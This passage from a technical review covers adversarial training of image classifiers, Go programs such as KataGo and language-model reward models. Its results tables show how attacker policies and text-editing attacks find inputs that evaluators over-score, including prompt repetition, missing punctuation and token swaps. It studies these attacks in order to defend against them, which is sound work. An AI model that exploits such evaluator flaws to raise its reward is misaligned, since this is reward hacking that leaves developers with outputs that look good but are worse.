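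The results of adversarial training depended heavily on the attacks used, and also on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks with a large limit on the change to each picture, it learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that such attacks produce. It did badly on unaltered pictures and had no resistance to attacks with several steps. Small networks trained on strong attacks assigned every picture to the same class.

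The failure rate depended on how the attacker made the pictures, even for the same network and the same limit on changes. The robust CIFAR-10 network failed on 14 per cent of pictures when a seven-step attack targeted an ordinary copy of the network, 36 per cent when it targeted a separately trained robust copy, and 50 per cent when it targeted the network itself. An evaluator that does well against attacks made for another model may therefore do much worse once a policy trains against it directly.

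One important difference weakens the comparison with text. Each of these pictures is a near copy of an original and keeps its label, so nobody has to judge it again. But a policy that trains on a reward model's scores can write anything, so someone has to judge how good each new text is.

### Rare errors can still be close

Making errors rarer hinders an attacker who samples at random much more than one who can search for errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) derives how these two effects are related. It considers a picture that a classifier gets right and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value in it. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is μ.

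If the classifier is linear, its errors lie beyond a flat boundary at some distance d from the original picture. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. This part is normal with standard deviation σ, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is 2.3σ away. At one in a million it is 4.8σ away, and at one in a billion it is 6.0σ away. So when the rate falls from 1 per cent to one in a million, finding an error by adding random noise takes 10,000 times as many attempts, but someone who can move straight towards the boundary only has to go about twice as far.

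High dimensions further widen the gap between random and aimed changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves it a distance of about 5.5. If 1 per cent of these noisy pictures cause errors, the formula gives a distance of only 0.23 to the nearest error.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most pictures came close to the relationship the formula predicts, in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noise. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted.

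Every classifier, linear or not, is also subject to a limit. If distance is measured from noisy pictures instead of clean ones, and fewer than half of the noisy pictures cause errors, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). Training can therefore push errors beyond a given distance from typical noisy pictures only if it makes errors rare enough. The five networks that Ford and colleagues examined were already close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by making errors in noise rarer.

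These results link a change in the tail's weight to the difficulty of an aimed attack. The formula is exact when the classifier's margin (how far it is from changing its answer) is normally distributed under noise. It fits roughly both with and without adversarial training, so training may have changed the scale of an already light tail rather than its class. This is only an inference, because the comparison used a single error rate of 1 per cent and the nearest error that an attack could find.

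Training on noise didn't remove all the errors either. One network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9 per cent of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test pictures. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, still had an error rate of at least one in 1,000 on about 40 per cent of test pictures. The remaining errors were spread over many pictures rather than a few hard ones.

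Text has no exact equivalent of Gaussian noise, so these distances can't be carried over to reward models, but the contrast between sampling at random and aiming for errors can. Best-of-n only samples, whereas reinforcement learning makes similar outputs more likely after each success, so rarer errors may delay reinforcement learning much less than best-of-n.

### Failure probabilities during robust training

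In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) came closest to tracking how the tail of a classifier's errors changes during training. They set out to measure how often a random change within a given limit makes a classifier fail, even when failures are far too rare to measure by ordinary sampling.

Their method, *multilevel splitting*, breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. Each altered picture gets a number s, the classifier's score for the best wrong class minus its score for the right one, so the classifier fails when s is at least zero. The procedure then goes as follows:

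1. Draw, say, 10,000 random changes and keep the tenth with the highest s. The lowest s among them becomes the first level.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level.
3. Keep the highest tenth again, which gives a new level, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

If this takes eight rounds, the probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸. Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts collisions. Exact methods had already established which of 500 properties could fail for this network. Webb's method found failures for all 172 properties that could fail. Ordinary sampling missed eight of these, even with ten billion draws.

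Webb and colleagues then trained a network on MNIST with 100 passes of ordinary training and another 100 using a robust method by Wong and Kolter. Over the first 50 robust passes, the limit on changes to each pixel grew from 0.01 to 0.1 of the brightness range. They measured failure probabilities on 50 test pictures, down to a floor of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

- For changes of up to 0.1, the network was already mostly robust before the robust phase began.
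- For changes of up to 0.2, failures became rarer, although training never used changes that large.
- For changes of up to 0.3, robustness began to *decline* after about 20 passes.

So training reduced tail weight somewhat beyond the changes it covered, but at three times the trained limit the network eventually began to get worse, even while it was still learning to withstand larger changes. Wong and Kolter's method minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, so adversarial training in the narrower sense, which uses attacks that someone has found, might behave differently.

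The same procedure could measure the tail's class. About one random change in 10ᵏ exceeds the kth level, so the levels trace the tail function of s. Plotting them before and after training would show whether the tail's shape had changed, over as many as a hundred orders of magnitude of probability. Webb and colleagues used the levels to calculate a failure probability for each picture and did not compare tail shapes.

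For a reward model, s could be the score minus some threshold, and the small random steps could be edits to a text. But an edit can change how good the text is. Webb and colleagues also warn that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective attacker, who can find failures too rare for the method to detect.

### Errors on other kinds of change

The decline at 0.3 suggests that errors can move to inputs outside the threat model. Mądry and colleagues also found that their robust network's accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply soon after changes exceeded the limit used in training. But a network can fail outside its threat model because it was never accurate there, so showing that errors moved requires finding inputs that the ordinary network handled better.

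Ford and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on pictures with fog, blur and other changes that leave the label the same.

| Test pictures | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average over all kinds of change | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10, glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, most severe fog | 76.6% | 44.2% |
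| CIFAR-10, most severe change of contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% |
| MNIST, random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| MNIST, normal noise with σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| MNIST, pepper noise (random black pixels) | 81.4% | 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced errors on average, and greatly reduced them for glass blur. But on the most severe changes of contrast, it raised the error rate from 14 to 45 per cent. The adversarially trained network lost only about 8 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is far too little to explain this rise, so many of these errors are new. The effect was even larger for pepper noise on MNIST.

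The probable cause on MNIST is that the network learned to *threshold* the picture, treating each pixel as either dark or light. This was an easy way to meet the training objective because it cancels small changes to every pixel, which is how the training attacks worked. It was of little use elsewhere, and does nothing about a few pixels that turn completely black.

Robust classifiers make errors under fog or low contrast, even though these don't change a picture's true class. Tramèr and colleagues produced a different kind of error by making small edits that did change the true class, which the robust classifiers ignored. The average robustness figure for the threat model used in training would not reveal either problem.

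The obvious lesson for a developer of text evaluators is to compare the old and new versions on ordinary outputs as well as on attacks, and to check each kind of output separately instead of relying on an overall average. The comparison with images is limited, though, because nobody optimised the fog to fool the classifier. The table shows error rates on a few fixed kinds of picture, whereas training would push a policy towards whichever kind of output has the errors that raise its score most.

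### Hardened Go programs

Go is closer to what a reward model faces in training, because an attacker can play any legal move and doesn't have to stay near an existing position. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, combines a search of possible moves with a neural network that estimates who will win from each position. The network is the evaluator, and an attacker wins by reaching positions that it badly misjudges.

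The best-known attack is *cyclic*. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned this attack by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The program can query KataGo's network without access to its weights, much as a policy receives scores from a reward model without access to how they are computed. The program otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

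*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first. From December 2022, they started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions based on the attack. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use. Those networks process the board in small local patches.

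In each case, researchers then trained new attackers against the defended program. In the table, *visits* measure how much the defender searches before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one was built from.

| Defence | Defender's visits | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
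|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

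The attackers' win rates against KataGo rose between May 2023 and May 2024, but more training didn't necessarily make KataGo weaker, because each of the three versions faced a different attacker. The two later attackers started from the one that had trained against the May 2023 version.

All three defences worked well against the original attack. After about five months of training on attack positions, KataGo won all 400 test games against the original attacker at 1,600 visits. That result would have been unlikely if its true loss rate were above 0.7 per cent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attacker, after further training, won 188 of 400 games, even though KataGo now used 4,096 visits. A developer who reran only the original attack would have concluded that the problem was practically solved.

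Updating an attack can also take little compute. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo needed 3,671 GPU-days, but 3,378 of these had gone into its predecessor. The remaining 293 are about 0.7 per cent of the 41,511 GPU-days that went into KataGo.

### What nine rounds of attack and defence achieved

During the nine rounds, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With a moderate amount of search, it quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against that attacker, but rarely 100 per cent. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

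Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions. At 256 visits, it won over 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. At this level of search, nine rounds of training had therefore not increased the compute needed for a new attack.

The defence did better with more search. The same attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, where its training stalled. Another new attacker won 91 per cent at 512 visits and also failed at high visit counts. The last attacker from the nine rounds won at high visit counts, but needed much more training. The defence reduced the weight of the tail for the attacks used in training and delayed the onset of the tail for some new ones, provided the program searched enough.

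The nine rounds also had a price. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games.

The results on search in Go might matter for AI judges, which can reason for more or less time before giving a verdict. But longer reasoning may not fix a judge's errors, since sixteen times as much search lowered the strongest attackers' win rates only from 75 to 56 per cent and from 59 to 42 per cent. Many evaluators also score an answer in a single pass, so they have no search to increase.

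These experiments cannot show a change in scale or class, because they recorded how many games KataGo lost, not how wrong its network was. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did measure the size of errors, but for a different kind of repair: adding transformer layers to a convolutional network and training it on human games. On cyclic positions, the mean squared error was 1.07, against 2.58 for a purely convolutional network, so the root-mean-square error was about a third smaller. The cyclic attack's success rate, measured on 24 existing games, was 24 per cent, against 70 per cent for the convolutional network.

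That is a real reduction in scale and weight, but Ju and colleagues measured it on games from an attacker that had trained against another program. Such a test can understate how often a program would lose to an attacker trained against it. At 512 visits, the vision transformer of Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5 per cent of games to the original attacker. After that attacker had trained against the transformer for about 400 more GPU-days, the transformer lost 78 per cent, even with 65,536 visits.

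### Did the weakness move, or was it there all along?

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suspected that convolutional networks caused the vulnerability and that training on the cyclic attack only moved it around, "like squeezing a balloon". The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against blaming convolutional networks. The nine rounds provide some evidence about whether training only moves the vulnerability.

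Tseng and colleagues found that attackers trained against a new version of KataGo generally beat the older versions too, and the last attacker beat all of them. If training had moved the weakness, a new attack should have worked on the newest version but not on older ones. The flaw the last attacker exploited had probably been there from the start. Each new version of KataGo also kept beating the earlier attackers, so the repaired flaws did not return. KataGo seems to have had many separate flaws, and each round of training removed a few of them rather than moving them elsewhere. An attacker might have kept old tricks for old opponents, but this is less likely because its training data from earlier rounds had been replaced by then.

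The flaws were also closely related. Nearly all the successful attacks were cyclic, with differences in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A human player can defend against all of them in the same way, by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker closes in. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning this general defence. A text evaluator with an equivalent flaw would stop overrating one flattering phrase but still overrate its paraphrases.

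In a different kind of attack, against the December 2023 version, an attacker learned to make KataGo give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but won less often when KataGo searched more. These win rates alone don't show whether training on cyclic positions created this flaw or whether it already existed and nobody had found it.

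Go should be an easy case for adversarial training. The rules determine who won, KataGo is far better than its attackers at ordinary play, and the number of legal moves is limited. Text evaluators have none of these advantages. However, the attackers in Go were not penalized for strange play. A KL penalty discourages a policy from producing strange outputs, so the policy may not reach some flaws that an attacker without the penalty would exploit.

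### Wider training and wider testing

Tseng and colleagues still think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, since defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. They suggest, among other things, training against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, *league training* and PSRO, in another two-player game. In league training, a program plays against a varied collection of other programs. PSRO repeatedly adds a new program trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones.

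To measure how exploitable each trained program was, the researchers froze it and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. Programs from the population methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but the new opponents eventually won more than half their games against each of them.

The choice of attacker can also distort such comparisons. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers, about 22, were largely different for each defence. An attacker tuned to break the undefended system may therefore be a weak test of the defended one, and its lower success rate can make the tail of errors look lighter than it is.

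## What happens to a reward model that is trained on attacks against it?

Adversarial training of a reward model requires thousands of judgements about how good the attacking texts are, and unlike in Go, no rules determine the right answer. Researchers have mostly avoided collecting these judgements by producing texts whose quality they can guess in advance, then looking for those that the reward model scores wrongly.

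### Finding errors without human graders

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to check the first. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second model scores very low. One round goes as follows:

1. Rescale both models' scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
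2. Let the attacker, which starts as an ordinary chat model, answer ordinary prompts. If the target's score U₁ is above the average for the chat model's own answers to that prompt, the attacker earns U₁ − λU₂, where U₂ is the second model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. Otherwise it earns U₁ minus a large constant.
3. Train the attacker on these rewards by reinforcement learning, and collect its answers along the way.
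4. Keep an answer only if U₁ is above that average and U₁ − λU₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean for ordinary answers.
5. Pair each remaining answer with an ordinary answer that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary one as better. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The large λ keeps the attacker away from good answers. If λ is 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 5 and 2 gets −15. The two models disagree by 3 points in both cases, but only the first answer is likely to be bad. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two scores equally, the attack's success rate under a strict test fell from 93 to 16 per cent.

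The same weighting steers the attacker away from errors that both models share. If both wrongly give a bad answer a score of 4, the attacker earns −36 and learns to avoid that answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss errors shared by all the reward models. In some of their experiments, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so shared errors may well have been common.

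To test whether disagreement between reward models indicates a bad answer, one experiment treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of each answer and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. On ordinary answers, disagreement between two small models had almost no correlation with the large model's score (−0.05). On the attacker's answers, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning only when it is extreme.

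*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes REFORM, a method that needs only one reward model and builds each answer token by token. To find bad answers that the reward model scores too highly, REFORM has a policy trained on reversed preferences propose five likely next tokens at each step. It then picks one that the reward model scores highly, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To find good answers that score too low, it takes proposals from a well-trained policy and looks for low scores. REFORM treats an answer as good or bad based on which policy proposed its tokens. Allowing ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more over-scored bad answers, but they were less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept to five. This leaves errors on strange text out of the training data.

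*Adversarial reward auditing* is a related approach, which *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes.

### Attacks on leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that were then among the best on a standard benchmark. Four people judged 50 samples for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacking answer and the people preferred the other one.

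| Reward model | Adv-RM | Policy trained too long on the reward model | Synonym swaps | Answers that Adv-RM found to be over-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repetitions of the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% | Long texts with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% | Answers without punctuation |

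With 50 samples, the figures of 83 and 79 per cent have a standard error of about 5 or 6 points, and even the perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 per cent. Two language models also judged the attacks and mostly agreed with the human judges, except that Llama 405B confirmed only 24 per cent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the attacks may fool AI judges too.

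The policies in the middle column were trained for three times as long as was best, yet people confirmed an error in only about a fifth of cases. The gap between these policies and Adv-RM was wider when the large reward model was used as the measure of true value. The strict test then required an answer to score above average with the target and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average with the large model. Adv-RM produced such answers on 93 to 100 per cent of prompts, and the over-trained policy on 1 to 3 per cent. Most of that policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A purpose-built attacker therefore finds errors that an ordinary policy has hardly begun to reach, and removing them does not necessarily change the errors that most affect that policy.

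Each reward model had a different flaw, and attacks on one rarely worked on another, so a developer can't rely on attacks that others have collected. But these differences help *ensembles*, which combine the scores of several reward models.

Suppose five reward models have independent errors, each with the tail x^(−2). Their average error exceeds a large x mainly when one model's error exceeds 5x, which has probability 5 · (5x)^(−2), or x^(−2)/5. Averaging therefore makes large errors five times rarer but does not change the exponent. A stricter ensemble subtracts a multiple of the models' standard deviation from their average. If one model in five over-scores an answer by e, the average rises by 0.2e and the standard deviation by 0.4e, so subtracting half the standard deviation cancels the error exactly. A large error then requires at least two models to make large errors on the same answer.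 This is much rarer when errors are independent, but the tail is still a power law. Neither ensemble helps against a flaw that all five models share.

This agrees with what researchers have observed. Bukharin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which ensembles slowed reward hacking without preventing it, and in their own synthetic experiments Adv-RM did at least as well as both kinds of ensemble. They also say that subtracting the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores may add noise to training, because disagreement is almost no guide to quality on ordinary answers.

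### Retraining on the attacks

After two rounds of Adv-RM, the attack no longer succeeded, even though Bukharin and colleagues had trained a new attacker against each new reward model. This shows lower tail weight for the outputs that this kind of attacker produces, but other attackers might still succeed. After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo still lost to attackers with a different training history. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that nobody had tried standard attacks on the Adv-RM reward models.

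Policies performed best when the reward model's training data included about 1,000 attacking answers, and adding more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them. This is plausible if an attacker tends to settle on one flaw, because training on more answers without punctuation would do little to help a reward model detect answers that repeat the prompt.

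Adv-RM tripled the compute used for training, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. Training an ordinary reward model took 32 GPU-hours, and training a policy on it took 192. Each of the two rounds of Adv-RM added 192 GPU-hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model.

A method called RRM needs no attacker and takes much less computation. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *RRM* that if 80 per cent of the preferred answers in a dataset are longer, a reward model can be 80 per cent accurate by counting tokens. They add pairs in which one or both answers were written for a different prompt. They label the answer to the right prompt as the winner, or label the pair a tie if both answers were written for other prompts. This makes length and formatting worse predictors of the winner. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. A policy trained with the new reward model won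 52 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, compared with 33 per cent for a policy trained with the old one.

Bukharin and colleagues found RRM quite a strong baseline, although their own method gave more stable training. They also tried 128 of RRM's mismatched answers as attacks, and none succeeded. The reward model apparently handled such pairs correctly already, yet training on them still helped. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may likewise come from weakening the link between style and score rather than from correcting the particular errors the attacker found.

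How the new examples enter training also matters. Pathmanathan and Huang generated failures for only 5 per cent of the original pairs. Since each pair can yield one over-scored and one under-scored answer, this enlarged the dataset by about 10 per cent, whereas their version of RRM used eight times the original data. When they retrained from scratch on everything, accuracy on one dataset went from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent, a difference of nine examples in 512 that could easily be chance. When they trained the finished reward model further on the failures alone, accuracy fell to 51.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. A developer who checked only the repaired failures could miss this drop.

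### Transfer between kinds of attack

A reward model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Tamber and colleagues made the broadest test of such *transfer*, with five kinds of training and four kinds of attack on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. They chose 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones, on which every reward model in the comparison ranked the good answer first. Three attacks then edited the worse answers:

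- *Character and word edits* insert, delete, duplicate or swap characters and words.
- *Gradient-guided swaps* use the reward model's own weights to choose replacement tokens that raise the score.
- *Fluent swaps* take their replacements from a language model that fills in blanks, so the text stays more natural. They need no access to the weights.

These attacks succeeded if the edited answer outscored the good one. The fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the *good* answer and succeeded if the score rose at all.

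The editing attacks ran for up to 512 steps. At each step, the search produced 256 variants, scored them and carried 16 texts forward, so it could score about 131,000 variants for each answer under attack.

Most of the training methods were simpler than the attacks. A single edit or insertion produced an altered copy x′ of each training text x, and the training loss included a penalty proportional to

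max(0, U(x′) − U(x))²,

so the model paid whenever the altered copy scored higher. Another method shifted the vectors that represent the tokens slightly in a harmful direction, as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels. A fifth rewarded similar scores for paraphrases. Combined training used everything except paraphrases.

The table gives success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets. The averages count each failed attack as 512 edits.

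| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Shifted token vectors | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
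| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Every method in the table made every attack at least slightly less successful, so there was some transfer, but it was uneven. Combined training cut the success of gradient-guided swaps by about a third and nearly eliminated the effect of inserted sentences. Fluent swaps, which no training method used, still worked 97 per cent of the time after combined training.

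Tamber and colleagues warn that such high success rates don't mean the training failed. An attack that used to need 49 edits can become much harder and still succeed within a budget of 512. The average number of edits is more informative, though failed attacks inflate it. Among successful attacks, fluent swaps needed about 45 edits on average before training and 70 after combined training, while gradient-guided swaps needed about 73 before and 141 after.

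Assuming the score gap that an attack has to close stayed the same, each fluent swap gained about a third less than before, and each gradient-guided swap gained about half as much as before. This is the clearest sign of a smaller *scale* in any of these experiments. The penalty makes the score smoother along the edits covered in training, and some of that smoothness extends to other edits. But the gains can still add up, so a longer search can produce a large error.

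Stronger training reduced the success of both attacks further. At the highest setting, training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of those swaps to 42.0 per cent and of fluent swaps to 89.7 per cent, with an average of 140 edits. Average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was 62.8 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent without adversarial training. The weakness against fluent swaps therefore depends partly on the strength of the training.

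Tamber and colleagues note that a single fluent swap can be valid in context, so a small rise in score may not be a mistake. Dozens of swaps usually make the text worse, but nobody checked every edited answer.

Training on a larger amount of ordinary data may provide similar protection. Tamber and colleagues also attacked a reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter language model but trained on 26 million preference pairs, apparently without adversarial training. Fluent swaps succeeded against it 89.7 per cent of the time and needed 180 edits on average, so it withstood them better than the model with combined training. Size did not explain this, because the versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters were both easier to attack.

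The weak result for paraphrases seems to conflict with *reWordBench* (2025), which reports that training on paraphrases also made reward models more robust to other kinds of change. On one hard set of questions, this training roughly halved the accuracy lost to these changes. The results probably differ because *reWordBench* applied fixed changes to the text, while Tamber and colleagues searched through thousands of edits for ones that worked. As with images, making errors rarer protects much better against random changes than against changes found by searching.

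### How the search budget affects the result

Tamber and colleagues tested a weak attack on a *retriever*, a model that scores passages for their relevance to a search query. They attacked it with character and word edits, before and after strong training on the same kind of edit.

| Search budget | Attack success without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 8,000 variants | 72.2% | 9.3% |
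| Up to about 131,000 variants | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training appears to have cut the failure rate by a factor of eight when the attacker had the small budget. With the large budget, the trained retriever was slightly more vulnerable than the untrained one had been with the small budget. Training therefore delayed the onset of failures, by increasing the search an attacker needs roughly sixteenfold.

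As with any success rate at a single threshold, this delay doesn't reveal how the tail changed. If the search drew its variants independently, large errors might have become 16 times rarer, but normal errors that all shrank by about 15 per cent would have had the same effect. (The real search builds on its own successes, so these figures are only illustrations.)

### Errors that move

Training on one kind of attack sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others. Tamber and colleagues' clearest example is a *reranker*, a model that sorts the passages a retriever has found. Training it on inserted sentences cut their success rate from 21.1 to 0.2 per cent. But it also raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9 to 100 per cent and reduced the edits they needed from 62 to 52. Light training on character and word edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21 to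 29 per cent.

The evidence that errors move is weaker for reward models. Training on shifted token vectors raised the success rate of attacks that insert sentences from 2.3 per cent to about 4 per cent at the weakest and strongest settings, but lowered it to 2.0 per cent in between. Because the effect changed direction twice as training got stronger, it may only reflect differences between training runs.

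Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested flaws of meaning instead of wording. They collected 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed, in 13 categories. In the legal and policy questions, for example, a flawed answer might cite false authority, leave out a necessary step of reasoning or drop the proper caveats. The answers in each pair were almost the same length, so a reward model could not succeed by preferring the shorter or longer one.

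Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of the test pairs overall, but their accuracy varied widely between categories of flaw. One model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good answer in every pair where the flawed answer had a particular reasoning fault, but in only 21 per cent of pairs where the flawed answer had lost its caveats. Every model had at least one category in which it was right in no more than 70 per cent of pairs. A search for high scores would lead towards answers with the type of flaw the model penalises least reliably, whatever its average accuracy.

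The researchers then trained each model further on flawed answers to legal and policy questions, mixed with ordinary preference data. With five ordinary pairs for each flawed one, average accuracy across the eight models rose from 62 to 70 per cent in their weakest categories and from 80 to 82 per cent in the others. The training seems to have reduced tail weight mainly in the weakest categories, with a little of the improvement carrying over to the rest.

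With only three ordinary pairs for each flawed one, one model, RM-Mistral, became much better at rejecting false authority and similar surface tricks (from 84 to 94 per cent) but worse at rejecting polished answers with other flaws (from 72 to 65 per cent). With five ordinary pairs for each flawed one, its accuracy rose in both groups. The shift in errors was therefore avoidable and seems to have come from too little ordinary data.

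Liu, Bo and colleagues propose a different repair, which needs no further training. These reward models compute a score by multiplying a vector that represents the answer by a fixed vector of weights. For each category in which a model is weak, the researchers take the pairs it gets wrong and average the difference between the vectors for the flawed and good answers. They then remove the directions of these average differences from the weights. Accuracy in the weak categories rose to 86 per cent on average. Changing the tail class requires removing the source of large errors completely, which the edit could do if they all came from these directions. The remaining errors suggest that the directions capture only part of the problem. In the model that had overlooked missing caveats, the edit doubled accuracy on difficult conversations from 32 to 64 per cent but lowered accuracy on difficult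 mathematics from 36 to 29 per cent.

REFORM had a smaller side effect of this kind. Pathmanathan and Huang tested it on answers with extra verbiage, repeated phrases, misspellings or capital letters. They measured how often such a change made a reward model rank a good answer below a bad one after it had ranked the two correctly. The method improved robustness by 35 to 45 per cent on average, but it did slightly worse on capital letters. According to the paper's formula, this test measures *under-scoring* of good answers, so the figure is little evidence about the right-hand tail. The researchers don't claim universal robustness, and they expect that guarantees would require work on a model's internal representations instead of lists of altered texts.

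### A penalty on extreme scores

A developer can also try to restrain large scores without finding any attacks. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers by minimising

−log σ(U(better) − U(worse)),

where σ is the logistic function. This loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training continues to widen gaps on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that this makes the vectors behind the scores vary too much in length, and that the model then generalises badly. Their remedy, *batch sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the average score in each training batch. Unlike clipped rewards, which a developer cuts off after the fact, this changes the scores that the model learns to give.

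The printed formula penalizes outliers only indirectly, although Hong and colleagues describe the penalty as acting on them. Scores of 50, −50, 1 and −1 average zero and incur no penalty, while scores of 50, 1, −1 and 0 incur a penalty proportional to 156. A very high score for one answer can cancel a very low score for another, so the penalty mostly discourages batches whose scores are high or low overall.

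Whatever the mechanism, the vectors varied less in length after this training. The reward models also agreed more closely with a stronger reward model that stood in for true value, both on new prompts and on answers from unfamiliar language models. This is consistent with a smaller scale of error.

On a public benchmark, as the penalty grew from zero to its highest setting, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent on pairs with subtle differences but fell from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent on easy pairs. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent. This trade-off may be worthwhile, since Hong and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy on the subtle pairs best predicts how well a trained policy will do.

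### Policies trained on the repaired reward models

The most relevant test is to train a policy on the repaired reward model, because that policy differs from the attacker whose outputs were used in the repair. Bukharin and colleagues did this with 8-billion-parameter policies. With an Adv-RM reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic experiments, where the large reward model stood in for true value, they saw minimal reward hacking, but the best true value a policy reached rose only slightly.

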